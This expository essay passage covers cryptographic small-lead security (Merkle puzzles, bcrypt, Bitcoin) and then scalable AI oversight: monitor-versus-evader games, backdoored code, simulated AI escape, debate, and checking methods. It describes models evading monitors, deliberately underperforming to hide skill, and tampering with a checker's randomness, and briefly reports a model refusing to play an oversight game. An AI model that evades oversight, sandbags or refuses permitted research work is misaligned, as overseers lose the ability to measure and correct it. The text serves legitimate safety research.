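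2. Bob picks one puzzle at random and tries the weak keys until the constant appears, which tells him that he has opened it correctly.
3. Bob sends the identifier back to Alice openly and keeps the secret key.
4. Alice looks up the identifier in her list and finds the same secret key.

Eve hears the identifier too, but she can't tell which puzzle it came from without opening them. She has to open half of them on average and all n at worst. Each takes up to n trials to open, so she needs at most n² trials, while Alice makes n puzzles and Bob needs at most n trials.

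The table shows what this means if Alice and Bob's machines make or try a million puzzle keys a second. The attack times are worst-case, and the data sizes assume 50 bytes per puzzle.

| n | Time for Alice or Bob | Data sent | Attack at the same speed | Attack a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1 second | 50 megabytes | 11.6 days | 1 second |
| 10⁹ | 17 minutes | 50 gigabytes | 32,000 years | 11.6 days |
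| 10¹² | 11.6 days | 50 terabytes | 32 billion years | 32,000 years |

At n = one million, Eve has to do a million times as much work as Bob. If her machine is a million times faster than his, she finishes as soon as he does. Alice and Bob then have to do a thousand times as much work to make her spend 11.6 days again, and a million times as much to make her attack last a million times as long as their own set-up.

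If everyone's machines improve together, by contrast, faster computers favour the defender. In his project proposal, *Establishing secure communications between seperate secure sites over insecure communication lines*, Merkle considered two sites that could each make 1,000 guesses a second and were willing to spend ten seconds. An enemy with comparable technology would need about a day. If everyone's machines became ten times faster, the same ten seconds would hold off the enemy for about ten days. This advantage depends on the assumption of comparable technology, which bounds the enemy's computing power relative to the defender's.

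Eve might also find Bob's puzzle by luck, with a one in ten chance if she can open only a tenth of the puzzles. A 1975 draft reprinted by Merkle (2002), in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels (1974)*, suggests that Bob solve a few puzzles, so that Eve has to find all of them. If he solves three and combines the keys, her chance falls to about one in a thousand, and with six it falls to about one in a million. Bob's work grows only threefold or sixfold. But if Eve can open every puzzle, Bob gains little by solving more.

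*On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021) says that a lead of this kind could be good enough on modern machines but concludes that the puzzles are probably impractical, partly because the amount of data grows roughly in proportion to n.

### Why the gap cannot be wider

Barak and Mahmoody (2008) proved in *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal* that no protocol relying only on an ideal hash function can force Eve to do n³ or n¹⁰ work. They model this function as a random oracle, a box that returns a random output for each new input and the same output whenever anyone repeats that input. Merkle's puzzles work in this model, where each trial of a weak key is a query to the box.

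Suppose Alice and Bob each ask at most n questions and end up with the same key with probability ρ. Under the theorem, an eavesdropper, Eve, who asks on the order of n²/δ² questions can find Bob's key with probability at least ρ − δ, for any δ between 0 and ρ. If Alice and Bob always agree, for example, Eve can find the key at least 90 per cent of the time with a fixed multiple of 100n² questions.

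A rough count shows why about n² questions are enough for Eve. Alice and Bob can gain an advantage over her only through questions that both of them asked. Suppose Eve asks every question that, given what she knows so far, has at least a 1 in 100n chance of being one that Alice or Bob asked. Alice and Bob ask at most 2n questions between them, so on average Eve runs out after at most 200n². Any question of Alice's that Eve missed has less than a 1 in 100n chance of also being one of Bob's. Alice has at most n such questions, so the chance that any of them overlaps with Bob's is below one in a hundred. This last step treats Alice's and Bob's remaining questions as independent, but they may not be, and most of the difficulty in the real proof comes from handling that dependence.

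The best earlier attack, by Impagliazzo and Rudich in 1989, needed about n⁶ questions. That left open the possibility of a protocol that takes 10⁹ operations to run and 10⁵⁴ to break, which would be safe enough for most purposes. The new theorem shows that breaking such a protocol takes at most around 10¹⁸ operations.

The theorem means that designers can't prove a wider gap from the strength of a hash function alone if they use the function only by feeding in inputs and reading outputs. It doesn't give a practical way to break every such protocol, because it counts only Eve's questions to the box, and the rest of her computation could be enormous.

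Public-key systems such as RSA appear to give the defender a much wider lead because their mathematical problems have more structure. That structure may also contain weaknesses, such as the hidden symmetry that ended HAWK. Barak and Mahmoody suggest that if the structured systems failed, people might turn to something like Merkle's puzzles. The defender's lead would then be narrower, but it would depend on fewer assumptions about structure.

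Even this fallback depends on the kind of machine the attacker has. A quantum computer can search n² possibilities in about n steps, so it would eliminate the defender's lead in Merkle's original protocol. Researchers have since designed a protocol for ordinary computers that forces a quantum attacker to ask almost n^1.5 questions. At n = one million, ignoring constant factors, the defender's lead is about a thousandfold.

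### Slowing down both sides

A computer that checks passwords usually stores a hash of each one, so a thief who steals the hashes has to guess passwords and hash each guess. The thief can do this on other machines, where the original computer can't limit the number of attempts.

Unix's password-hashing function, crypt, was slow by the standards of the 1970s. Provos and Mazières (1999), in *A Future-Adaptable Password Scheme*, estimate that a VAX-11/780 minicomputer could compute it 3.6 times a second in 1977. By the time of their paper, a fast workstation with optimised software could compute it 214,000 times a second. Attackers could therefore test guesses about 59,000 times faster, a gain of about 16 bits, but the passwords people chose had not gained 16 bits of randomness.

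The password-hashing function bcrypt has an adjustable setting, c, and repeats its slowest step 2ᶜ times. Raising c by one doubles the time for each guess, so an administrator can cancel out a doubling in computer speed. It also doubles the time for each legitimate login. The ratio of the attacker's work to the defender's therefore stays equal to the number of passwords the attacker has to try.

Suppose users will wait one second for a login, and the administrator sets c so that a login takes that long. The table gives the time needed to try every possible password of two kinds. The third column is for one workstation attacking crypt, the fourth is for a machine as fast as the defender's attacking bcrypt, and the last is for a machine a million times faster than the defender's.

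| Password | Possibilities | crypt | bcrypt, same speed | bcrypt, a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from a list of a million | 10⁶ | 5 seconds | 11.6 days | 1 second |
| Eight random lower-case letters | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 11 days | 6,600 years | 2.4 days |

The slower function helps a great deal, but an attacker who is a million times faster than the login computer can undo the gain. The administrator could raise c another twenty steps, but each login would then take 12 days. Extra random letters would solve the problem, since each multiplies the attacker's work by 26 and hardly affects the login time, but users will memorise only a limited number.

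Provos and Mazières express this limit mathematically. They call the probability of the most common password the distribution's predictability. They consider a password function secure if an attacker's chance of learning anything is at most proportional to the attacker's work multiplied by the predictability. If one user in 200 chooses the most common password, a thief who tries it first opens one account in 200 with a single guess each, however slow the function is.

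Bcrypt's designers also tried to stop attackers from using special methods to hash passwords faster than defenders. Someone had found a way to speed up crypt by treating a 64-bit processor as 64 one-bit processors, which helped with bulk guessing but not with a single login. This trick needs fixed tables, so bcrypt keeps changing its tables as it runs. It also mixes a random 128-bit value, called a salt, into each password's hash. Attackers therefore can't prepare one list of hashed guesses that works for every account, and trying a guess against a thousand accounts takes a thousand times as much work as trying it against one.

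### Bitcoin's race between two chains

Bitcoin has no bank to keep the official list of payments, so a buyer could try to double spend by paying, receiving the goods and then replacing the record of the payment with one that returns the money. In *Bitcoin* (2008), Nakamoto proposed to prevent this by making the record take a lot of computation to rewrite.

Computers called miners collect payments into blocks. To add a block, a miner has to find, by trial and error, a number that makes the block's hash begin with a required number of zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the average work, but anyone can check the result with a single hash. Every block also includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an old payment means redoing its block and all later blocks. Users accept the chain that contains the most work.

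The network adjusts the required number of zero bits so that a block arrives about every ten minutes. If everyone's machines became a million times faster, the network would require about twenty more zero bits and the race would continue as before. The outcome therefore depends on the attacker's share, q, of all the computing power in the race, however large the attacker's total is. The honest miners have the remaining share, p = 1 − q.

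Suppose an attacker is secretly building an alternative chain and is one block behind. Let a be the chance that the attacker ever draws level. The attacker finds the next block with probability q and draws level. The honest miners find it with probability p, which leaves the attacker two blocks behind. The attacker must then make up one block twice, which has probability a². So a = q + pa², which has the solutions 1 and q/p. If q is less than p, a is q/p, and the chance of making up z blocks is (q/p)ᶻ. An attacker who has a tenth of the computing power and is five blocks behind has a one in 59,049 chance of catching up. An attacker with half or more of the computing power is certain to catch up eventually.

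A seller who waits for z blocks after the one containing the payment doesn't know how many blocks the attacker has secretly found in that time. Nakamoto estimates this number with a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events, whose average here is λ = zq/p. The chance that the attacker succeeds is then

P = 1 − Σ (λᵏe^(−λ)/k!) · (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)),

where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = z. The term with k covers the case in which the attacker has already found k blocks and still has to make up z − k. The next table gives the smallest z that keeps P below 0.1 per cent, with waiting times based on ten minutes a block.

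| Attacker's share q | Honest power for each unit of the attacker's | Blocks to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.0 | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 0.15 | 5.7 | 8 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 11 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 15 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 24 | 4 hours |
| 0.35 | 1.9 | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes |
| 0.40 | 1.5 | 89 | 14 hours 50 minutes |
| 0.45 | 1.2 | 340 | 2.4 days |

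At q = 0.49, the same formula gives a wait of about 8,100 blocks, or eight weeks. When q is close to one half, halving the difference between the two shares roughly quadruples the wait, and at one half no wait is long enough.

When the attacker has less than half the computing power, however, even a small lead can give the defender strong protection. Honest miners with 2.3 times the attacker's computing power would have almost no protection under Merkle's method. In Bitcoin, a seller facing that attacker can cut the attack's chance of success to 0.06 per cent by waiting 25 blocks, or to about 0.00006 per cent by waiting 50. Doubling the wait in this case makes the attack a thousand times less likely to succeed, so the number of blocks acts like a security parameter.

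These figures somewhat understate the wait. Nakamoto assumed that the honest miners' blocks took exactly the average time, but a slow run gives the attacker longer to work. Allowing for this raises the wait from 5 blocks to 6 at q = 0.10, and from 340 to 539 at q = 0.45. The calculation also covers only one strategy, in which the attacker builds a hidden chain. Li, Guo and Ren (2020) point out in *Close Latency–Security Trade-off for the Nakamoto Consensus* that the best proven guarantees had required waits several orders of magnitude longer than this strategy suggests, which made them too loose to use. They derived upper and lower limits that lie much closer together.

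### What a small lead requires

These calculations are possible because they count the attacker's and defender's resources in the same units: trials of a puzzle key, evaluations of a password function, or hashes. Even then, a seller can't work out q from Bitcoin's records. The rate of new blocks and their difficulty give a good estimate of the total computing power in use, but they don't show who controls it or how many machines an attacker is keeping in reserve. Computing power would also be a poor measure if the attacker had a shortcut for finding valid blocks, because the attacker could then win the race with fewer hashes.

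Someone also has to maintain the lead. The security of crypt declined for two decades because nobody could adjust the amount of computation each hash required, and bcrypt's will decline too if administrators leave that amount unchanged. Bitcoin miners earn new coins and transaction fees, which gives them a reason to keep adding machines. Nakamoto argued that even an attacker with most of the computing power should find it more profitable to earn these rewards than to undermine the currency. But an attacker who wanted to destroy Bitcoin might not care about the rewards.

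Keeping the lead is expensive because the defender's spending has to rise in proportion to the attacker's. To hold an attacker with $1 billion of mining machines to a tenth of the total mining power, honest miners need equally efficient machines worth $9 billion. If only the attacker becomes nine times as powerful, the lead disappears. Against an ordinary cipher, the same improvement would remove just over three bits of security.

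The defender also needs a second parameter that turns a modest lead into a small chance of failure. In Bitcoin, this is the number of blocks a seller waits for, and in Merkle's method it is the number of puzzles Bob solves. In password storage, it is the randomness of the password, but users choose that. The administrator can only slow the guessing, so bcrypt can preserve a lead but can't enlarge it.

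Such a parameter works only if success in one round doesn't make success in the next more likely. Bitcoin's design comes close to this, because finding one block doesn't help the attacker find the next. Bob achieves it by choosing his puzzles at random. If the rounds aren't independent, adding more may help very little, as with the panels of AI checkers that shared a blind spot.

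## How well can a weaker overseer check a stronger system?

An AI system and its overseer have no common unit like the hashes in Bitcoin's race, so a relative bound for them first requires a way to measure the gap. Some researchers have measured it by having language models play against each other, one as the overseer and one as the system trying to get past it, and counting how often each side wins.

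These contests belong to research on scalable oversight, which aims to let weaker overseers judge the work of stronger systems. In one method, called debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. In another, one model criticises another's work before the overseer decides whether to accept it. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, so nearly everything we know about them comes from experiments.

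### Rating both sides

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the main attempt to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and an evader, called Houdini. The Guard wins if it catches or stops Houdini.

They ran the models against each other many times and summarised the results with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If the overseer's rating is O and the evader's is E, the overseer's chance of winning is

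P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E − O)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11, and one rated 800 points below wins one in 101. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 100 points to every rating doesn't change the odds. Each model gets separate ratings for overseeing and evading, because it may be better at one than the other.

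This scale is defined so that the odds double with every 120 points, which means an overseer 2,000 points ahead would lose only about once in 100,000 games. Engels and colleagues mention the same figure as a safety standard, since US rules limit civil aircraft to fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. The rating gap looks rather like a security parameter, but a defender can't choose to increase it as they would lengthen a key, because ratings only summarise the results of games.

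### From general ability to skill at a game

Developers can't use a rating for one game to predict how well the next model will play it. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for a link between skill at each game and general ability, which they measured with scores from Chatbot Arena. On that website, people read two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. A gap of 400 Arena points means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in 11.

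They propose that skill at a game stays flat at first, then rises in a straight line, then goes flat again. If g is the general rating, the game rating is

- E₁ when g is below some threshold g₁, because the model is too weak to play properly;
- E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g lies between g₁ and a higher threshold g₂;
- E₂ when g is above g₂, because nobody can play the game any better.

The slope α is the number of game points a model gains for each general point it gains. If α is 2, a model that gains 200 Arena points gains 400 game points, and its odds of winning against the same opponent rise tenfold.

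All three stages appeared in a simple counting game. Players take turns counting upwards from 1, saying between one and four numbers each turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The weakest models often broke the rules, play improved steadily across the middle range, and the best models played perfectly. The first player can always win by saying only "1" and ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. Once the first player knows this strategy, the second player's ability makes no difference. An oversight task with the same property would need no limit on the capability gap between overseer and system.

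The four oversight games are less tidy:

- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out through discussion which other player is secretly working against them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one without seeing the source material.
- In Backdoor Code, a model tries to hide a flaw in a working program, and the overseer has to say whether the program contains one.
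- In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor, while a third narrates and chooses the winner.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers' ratings rose faster with general ability than evaders' ratings did. In Debate, the judges improved, but the debaters' ratings hardly changed. Evaders' ratings rose faster only in Backdoor Code, though overseers still had higher ratings among the tested models.

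In Backdoor Code, stronger models produced more working flaws, but each working flaw was about as likely to escape notice as a weaker model's. An evader loses the game if it can't write a working flaw or if the overseer finds the flaw. Both failures affect the rating in the same way, though a developer would want to know which is becoming rarer.

### A chain of overseers

An overseer that can't check a much stronger system might still be able to check a slightly stronger one. Once trusted, that system could check one slightly stronger than itself, and so on up to the system that originally needed checking. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

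Every step has to succeed, because a system that gets past its overseer becomes the overseer of the next system. If the steps are independent, the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step. Adding steps makes each one easier but gives the chain more chances to fail, so there is usually a best number of steps.

The calculation is simplest when both slopes are 1. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and let h be the overseer's head start, meaning the number of points by which a model's rating as overseer exceeds its rating as evader. With n equal steps, each overseer is D/n points behind in general ability but has a head start of h. The chance that the chain succeeds is therefore

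P(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − h)/400)]^(−n).

The table gives the results for a gap of 800 points, with and without a head start of 400.

| Steps | Each step succeeds, head start 400 | Whole chain succeeds, head start 400 | Whole chain succeeds, no head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0.83% |
| 3 | 68.3% | 31.9% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 33.3% | 0.33% |
| 5 | 79.9% | 32.6% | 0.19% |
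| 8 | 84.9% | 27.0% | 0.03% |

With the head start, four steps are best and raise the chance of success from 9 to 33 per cent. Without it, each added step lowers the chance of success, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best. Even a very small step then succeeds only about half the time, because the two players are almost evenly matched, and a chain of small steps needs many of them to succeed in a row.

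When the head start h is large, the chain's chance of failure is roughly the number of steps n multiplied by the chance of failure at each step, or n × 10^((D/n − h)/400), where D is the total gap. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero shows that failure is least likely when n = D × ln 10 / 400, which means steps of about 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6 steps, and nine steps worked best in the researchers' simulations.

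The best step size depends on the head start but not on the gap. A wider gap therefore needs more steps of the same difficulty, so the chance of success falls exponentially as the gap widens, though more slowly than it would without nesting. With a head start of 400 points, the best step is about 200 points and succeeds 76 per cent of the time. The best chain of steps then succeeds 58 per cent of the time at a gap of 400 points, 33 per cent at 800, 19 per cent at 1,200 and 6 per cent at 2,000.

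A bigger head start helps much more. At a gap of 800 points, raising the head start from 400 to 800 cuts the best chain's failure rate from 67 to 12 per cent, and raising it to 1,200 cuts the rate to about 1.3 per cent. Each further 400 points divides the rate by about ten. The head start therefore works like key length in a cipher. A developer can look for tasks that favour the overseer, but has no general method for adding 400 points to the head start in a task that matters.

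If the overseer's slope differs from the evader's, the overseer's head start changes along the chain. An overseer with a steeper slope gains ground at each level, so later steps are easier. If the evader's slope is 1.5 and the overseer's is 1, a head start of 200 points disappears after 400 points of general ability. In the researchers' estimates for Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, but a single step was best for very strong systems.

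The steps may not be independent either. If they tend to succeed or fail together, the chain does better than the product suggests. Four steps that always share the same outcome succeed 76 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent. Shared errors make a panel less reliable, however, when one checker is enough to catch a flaw. A chain can also do worse than the product if imperfect checking at one step leaves the next overseer less reliable than its rating suggests. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps, so their results don't show which effect on a chain would be larger.

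### Success at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues applied this method to their fitted lines and chose the best number of steps for each game. The table gives the estimated chance of success when the final system is 400 Arena points above the first overseer.

| Game | Side with the steeper slope | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
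| Backdoor Code | Evader | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. Wargames has the lowest rate even though its overseers improve faster than its evaders. Faster improvement helps an overseer only after it has made up its initial disadvantage.

The rates generally fall further as the gap widens. The researchers' online summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, gives a near-zero chance of success when the gap exceeds about 1,000 points, but the paper's curve for Debate levels off near 50 per cent.

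None of these rates was measured in games across a 400-point gap. The tested models spanned only 274 Arena points, from 1,103 to 1,377. The estimates therefore extend the fitted lines beyond the data and assume that neither side reaches a plateau. The researchers ran most of the games between February and April 2025, with models far weaker than those of late 2026. The Debate ratings also rest on small samples of 20 questions from each of four collections. The exact percentages are therefore very uncertain, but even large errors would leave them far from one failure in 100,000.

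Engels and colleagues also consider a case in which the developer repeats the whole process at regular intervals and a single failure means permanent loss of control. If each round fails with probability p, the chance of still being in control after k rounds is (1 − p)ᵏ. This chance drops below one half after seven rounds if the failure rate is 10 per cent, after 693 rounds if it is 0.1 per cent, and after two rounds at the rate estimated for Debate.

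### When the stronger system helps

In these games, the evader always works against the overseer. Much of the earlier research was about whether a weak overseer could get useful work from a stronger system that was not necessarily resisting, and its results were more encouraging.

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, a method they called weak-to-strong generalization. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the question as whether the strong model could exceed the ability of its weak supervisor. Sometimes it did, which is possible because a strong model has already learned a great deal before this training starts. If the weak model's mistakes are random, the task may be easier to learn than the mistakes. But if the weak model always makes the same mistake on the same kind of question, the strong model can learn that mistake too. The method also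 relies on the strong model generalising in the way its supervisor intended, which an adversary might avoid doing.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge could not read, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges choose the right answer. Optimising the debaters for persuasiveness improved the judges' accuracy further. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate helped less on these tasks and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the gain in Khan's experiments may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. That is useful, but it doesn't show that a weak judge can follow a difficult argument.

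*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, again with nothing hidden from the judge. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, another copy criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. The paper compared this setup with one in which the judge heard only from the proposer. The last column of the table gives the change in a score out of 100 that counts correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

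| Stronger model and judge | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0, or 7.3 with simpler instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
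| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The critic helped in the first three pairs, where it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two pairs it was not better at this, and it made no significant difference. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain these results, since the larger Qwen pair has a gap of 8.5 percentage points and gained a lot, while the smaller Qwen pair has a gap of 13.2 points and showed no significant gain.

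The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. In the three successful pairs, judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves. With gpt-oss, the judge did so in 67 to 82 per cent of the reviewed cases when it heard only from the proposer, but in 16 to 31 per cent once a critic joined. It tended to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

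These results seem to conflict with those of Engels and colleagues, since the two pairs with the widest gaps in solving ability had some of the largest gains, but nobody had told the critics to mislead the judge. A larger lead over the judge makes a stronger model more useful if its criticism is honest and more dangerous if it is trying to deceive. A developer therefore can't use a limit on the capability gap to determine whether oversight will work without also knowing something about the stronger model's aims, which the oversight was supposed to establish.

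The format also matters, and different judges benefit from different formats. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested different judges with the same two advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. For the weakest judges, having the advisers work through their disagreement together beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average. For two stronger groups of judges, it trailed debate by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent. A weak judge may find an agreed answer easier to follow than an argument, but two dishonest advisers could agree on a wrong answer.

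### People as the weaker overseer

Most of these experiments use a weak model in place of a person, which is cheaper but may give the wrong answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, and recruited 507 people across their human experiments. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

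Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Talking to a single adviser, who might be arguing for either answer, didn't raise their accuracy. In the best group format, which weighted several people's votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

The AI judges began with better answers, but debate improved their accuracy less reliably. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, although the fall could have been due to chance. Larger AI panels didn't help significantly. When similar models discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

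The researchers estimated that the gap between debater and judge was among the widest for people, yet people benefited from debate more consistently than the AI judges did. This is good news for human oversight, and it means experiments with weak models may underestimate what people can do. Even after reading a debate, though, the human judges chose the wrong one of two answers 42 per cent of the time. The topics were deliberately hard for non-experts, so this isn't an error rate for oversight in general, but it shows that a method can improve accuracy and still be far from guaranteeing a correct answer.

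Training debaters against a particular judge may also change performance. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another experiment they describe, a model trained through debate was less likely to cheat to win rewards than one trained with a standard method. The evidence is mixed, and a gap measured before such training may be too small afterwards.

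### Can one number describe the gap?

Elo ratings place every player on a single scale, so they predict results even for pairs that have never met. Suppose monitor A beats evader X in 80% of games and evader Y in 50%, while monitor B beats evader X in 50%. The formula then predicts that monitor B will beat evader Y in only 20% of games. But if monitor B happens to know the trick that evader Y uses, it may win nearly every game. An attacker with several tricks could also choose one that a highly rated monitor doesn't know.

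The general scale has a similar problem. Engels and colleagues suggest that some models score well on Arena because voters like their style, not because the models are more intelligent. Arena also rates only models, but the first overseer in the chain is supposed to be a person, so the scale gives no value for the gap between that person and the first model.

The same 400-point gap gave estimates from 9.4 to 51.7 per cent depending on the game, so even a perfect general rating would not be enough. A developer has to measure the gap on the task that matters. Elasky and colleagues likewise recommend comparing critic and judge on the work in question before relying on debate. *The Oversight Gap*, a September 2026 experiment with nine models, found no link between a model's general capability and how far it fell short as a safety monitor, although a sample that small could reveal only a large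 effect.

Some gaps between an overseer and the system it checks concern computing time more than skill. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They do not prove this for all models.

### Measuring the gap in time

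A developer can rate a new model only after training it. Before that, the developer has to extend a line fitted to earlier models, which is risky because the first part of the curve is flat. Suppose that skill at evading a certain monitor stays very low until a model reaches 1,400 general points, then rises by two points for each additional general point. A developer whose best model has 1,380 points would see no trend. A successor with 1,600 points would be 400 points better at evading the monitor, and its odds of success would be ten times as high.

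Measuring small failure rates also takes many games. By the 3/N rule, a developer needs about 300,000 games without a failure to show that an overseer fails less than once in 100,000 games. The developer would have to repeat these games for each new model, and a chain of overseers would need a separate set for every step.

The games measure how well a model can evade oversight only if it is really trying. Engels and colleagues instructed their models to deceive, and acknowledge that models trained to behave adversarially would be a more realistic test. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that they left it out, so they couldn't measure how well it could have played.

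A system that played badly on purpose would be harder to notice, because it would receive a low rating. If it hid 400 points of skill, an overseer that expected to win 10 of every 11 games would win only half once the system started trying.

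## Can a weak checker be safe against a prover of any ability?

A system that hides its skill can spoil any measurement of the capability gap. For some tasks, the checker doesn't need that measurement. Computer scientists call whoever supplies an answer the prover, and they call a checking method sound if it accepts a false claim with at most a stated small probability. They can prove some methods sound without assuming anything about the prover's ability.

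### Checking a product without computing it

A simple example, which the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, checks the multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the usual method takes about n³ steps. Suppose a prover has done this and claims that A times B equals C. The checker then does the following:

1. Toss a coin n times and write the results as a column r of zeros and ones.
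2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two final columns are the same, and otherwise reject it.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only about n² steps, so the whole check takes about 3n². A correct C always passes, and a wrong one fails at least half the time. To see why, pick a wrong entry in C and suppose every coin has landed except the one that multiplies this entry. Switching that coin from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two final columns, in that entry's row, by the size of the error. The difference can't be zero for both values of the coin, so at least one of them makes the check fail.

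For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A prover who writes 51 instead of 50 passes if r is (0, 0) or (1, 0) but fails if r is (0, 1) or (1, 1).

After 40 rounds with new coin flips each time, the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹². The table compares the work of running 40 rounds with that of multiplying the matrices again.

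| n | Steps to multiply | Steps for 40 rounds | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁶ | none |
| 1,000 | 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 8 times |
| 10,000 | 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 83 times |
| 100,000 | 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹² | 830 times |

### Why the coins have to be fresh

Each extra round adds the same amount of work and at least halves the chance of error, so the number of rounds is a true security parameter. Adding AI checkers to a panel reduced the error much less, because they all missed any flaw in their shared blind spot. Freivalds' test has no fixed blind spot, because every wrong C fails on at least half of the possible columns and the prover has to hand over C before the checker tosses the coins.

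A prover who knows the coins in advance can cheat easily. If the checker in the example always used r = (1, 0), it would never test the second column of C, and the prover could write anything there. Choosing 40 values of r once and reusing them for every check would be no safer when n is above 40, because a prover who learned them could solve 40 equations to find errors that cancel out in every round.

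The one-time pad depends on the same kind of unpredictability. A developer who used Freivalds' test on an AI system would therefore have to stop the system from reading or influencing the checker's random numbers. The proof of soundness assumes the system can do neither, but a capable system might find a way to do so.

### One round of sum-check

A checker with enough time could multiply the matrices itself, but interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, let a checker verify answers it could never compute. The checker runs in polynomial time, tosses coins and questions a prover with unlimited computing power. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that such checkers can verify answers to every problem in PSPACE and no others. PSPACE is the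 class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time.

The proof uses a method called sum-check, in which the prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over every combination of zeros and ones. Take g(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y, with all arithmetic done modulo 101, so that only remainders after division by 101 count. The four values are 0, 3, 1 and 6, which add up to 10. Suppose the prover claims that the total is 12. The first round goes like this:

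1. The prover sends a formula for the sum over y alone, leaving x open. The true formula is g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 4x + 3.
2. The checker tests whether the formula's values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total. The true formula gives 3 + 7 = 10, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 6x + 3, which gives 3 + 9 = 12.
3. The checker picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 5, and puts it into the prover's formula, which gives 33. The prover now has to defend the claim that the sum over y at x = 5 is 33, but it is really 23.

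The prover escapes detection only if the checker picks an x where the true and false formulas agree. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance is at most one in 101. More generally, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points.

Each round removes one variable, and after the last round the checker computes g at a single point without the prover's help. With v variables and a prime p in place of 101, the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most vd/p. If v is 100, d is 3 and p is about 2⁶¹, the checker needs 100 rounds to check a sum of 2¹⁰⁰ terms, and the probability that it accepts a false claim is at most about one in eight quadrillion.

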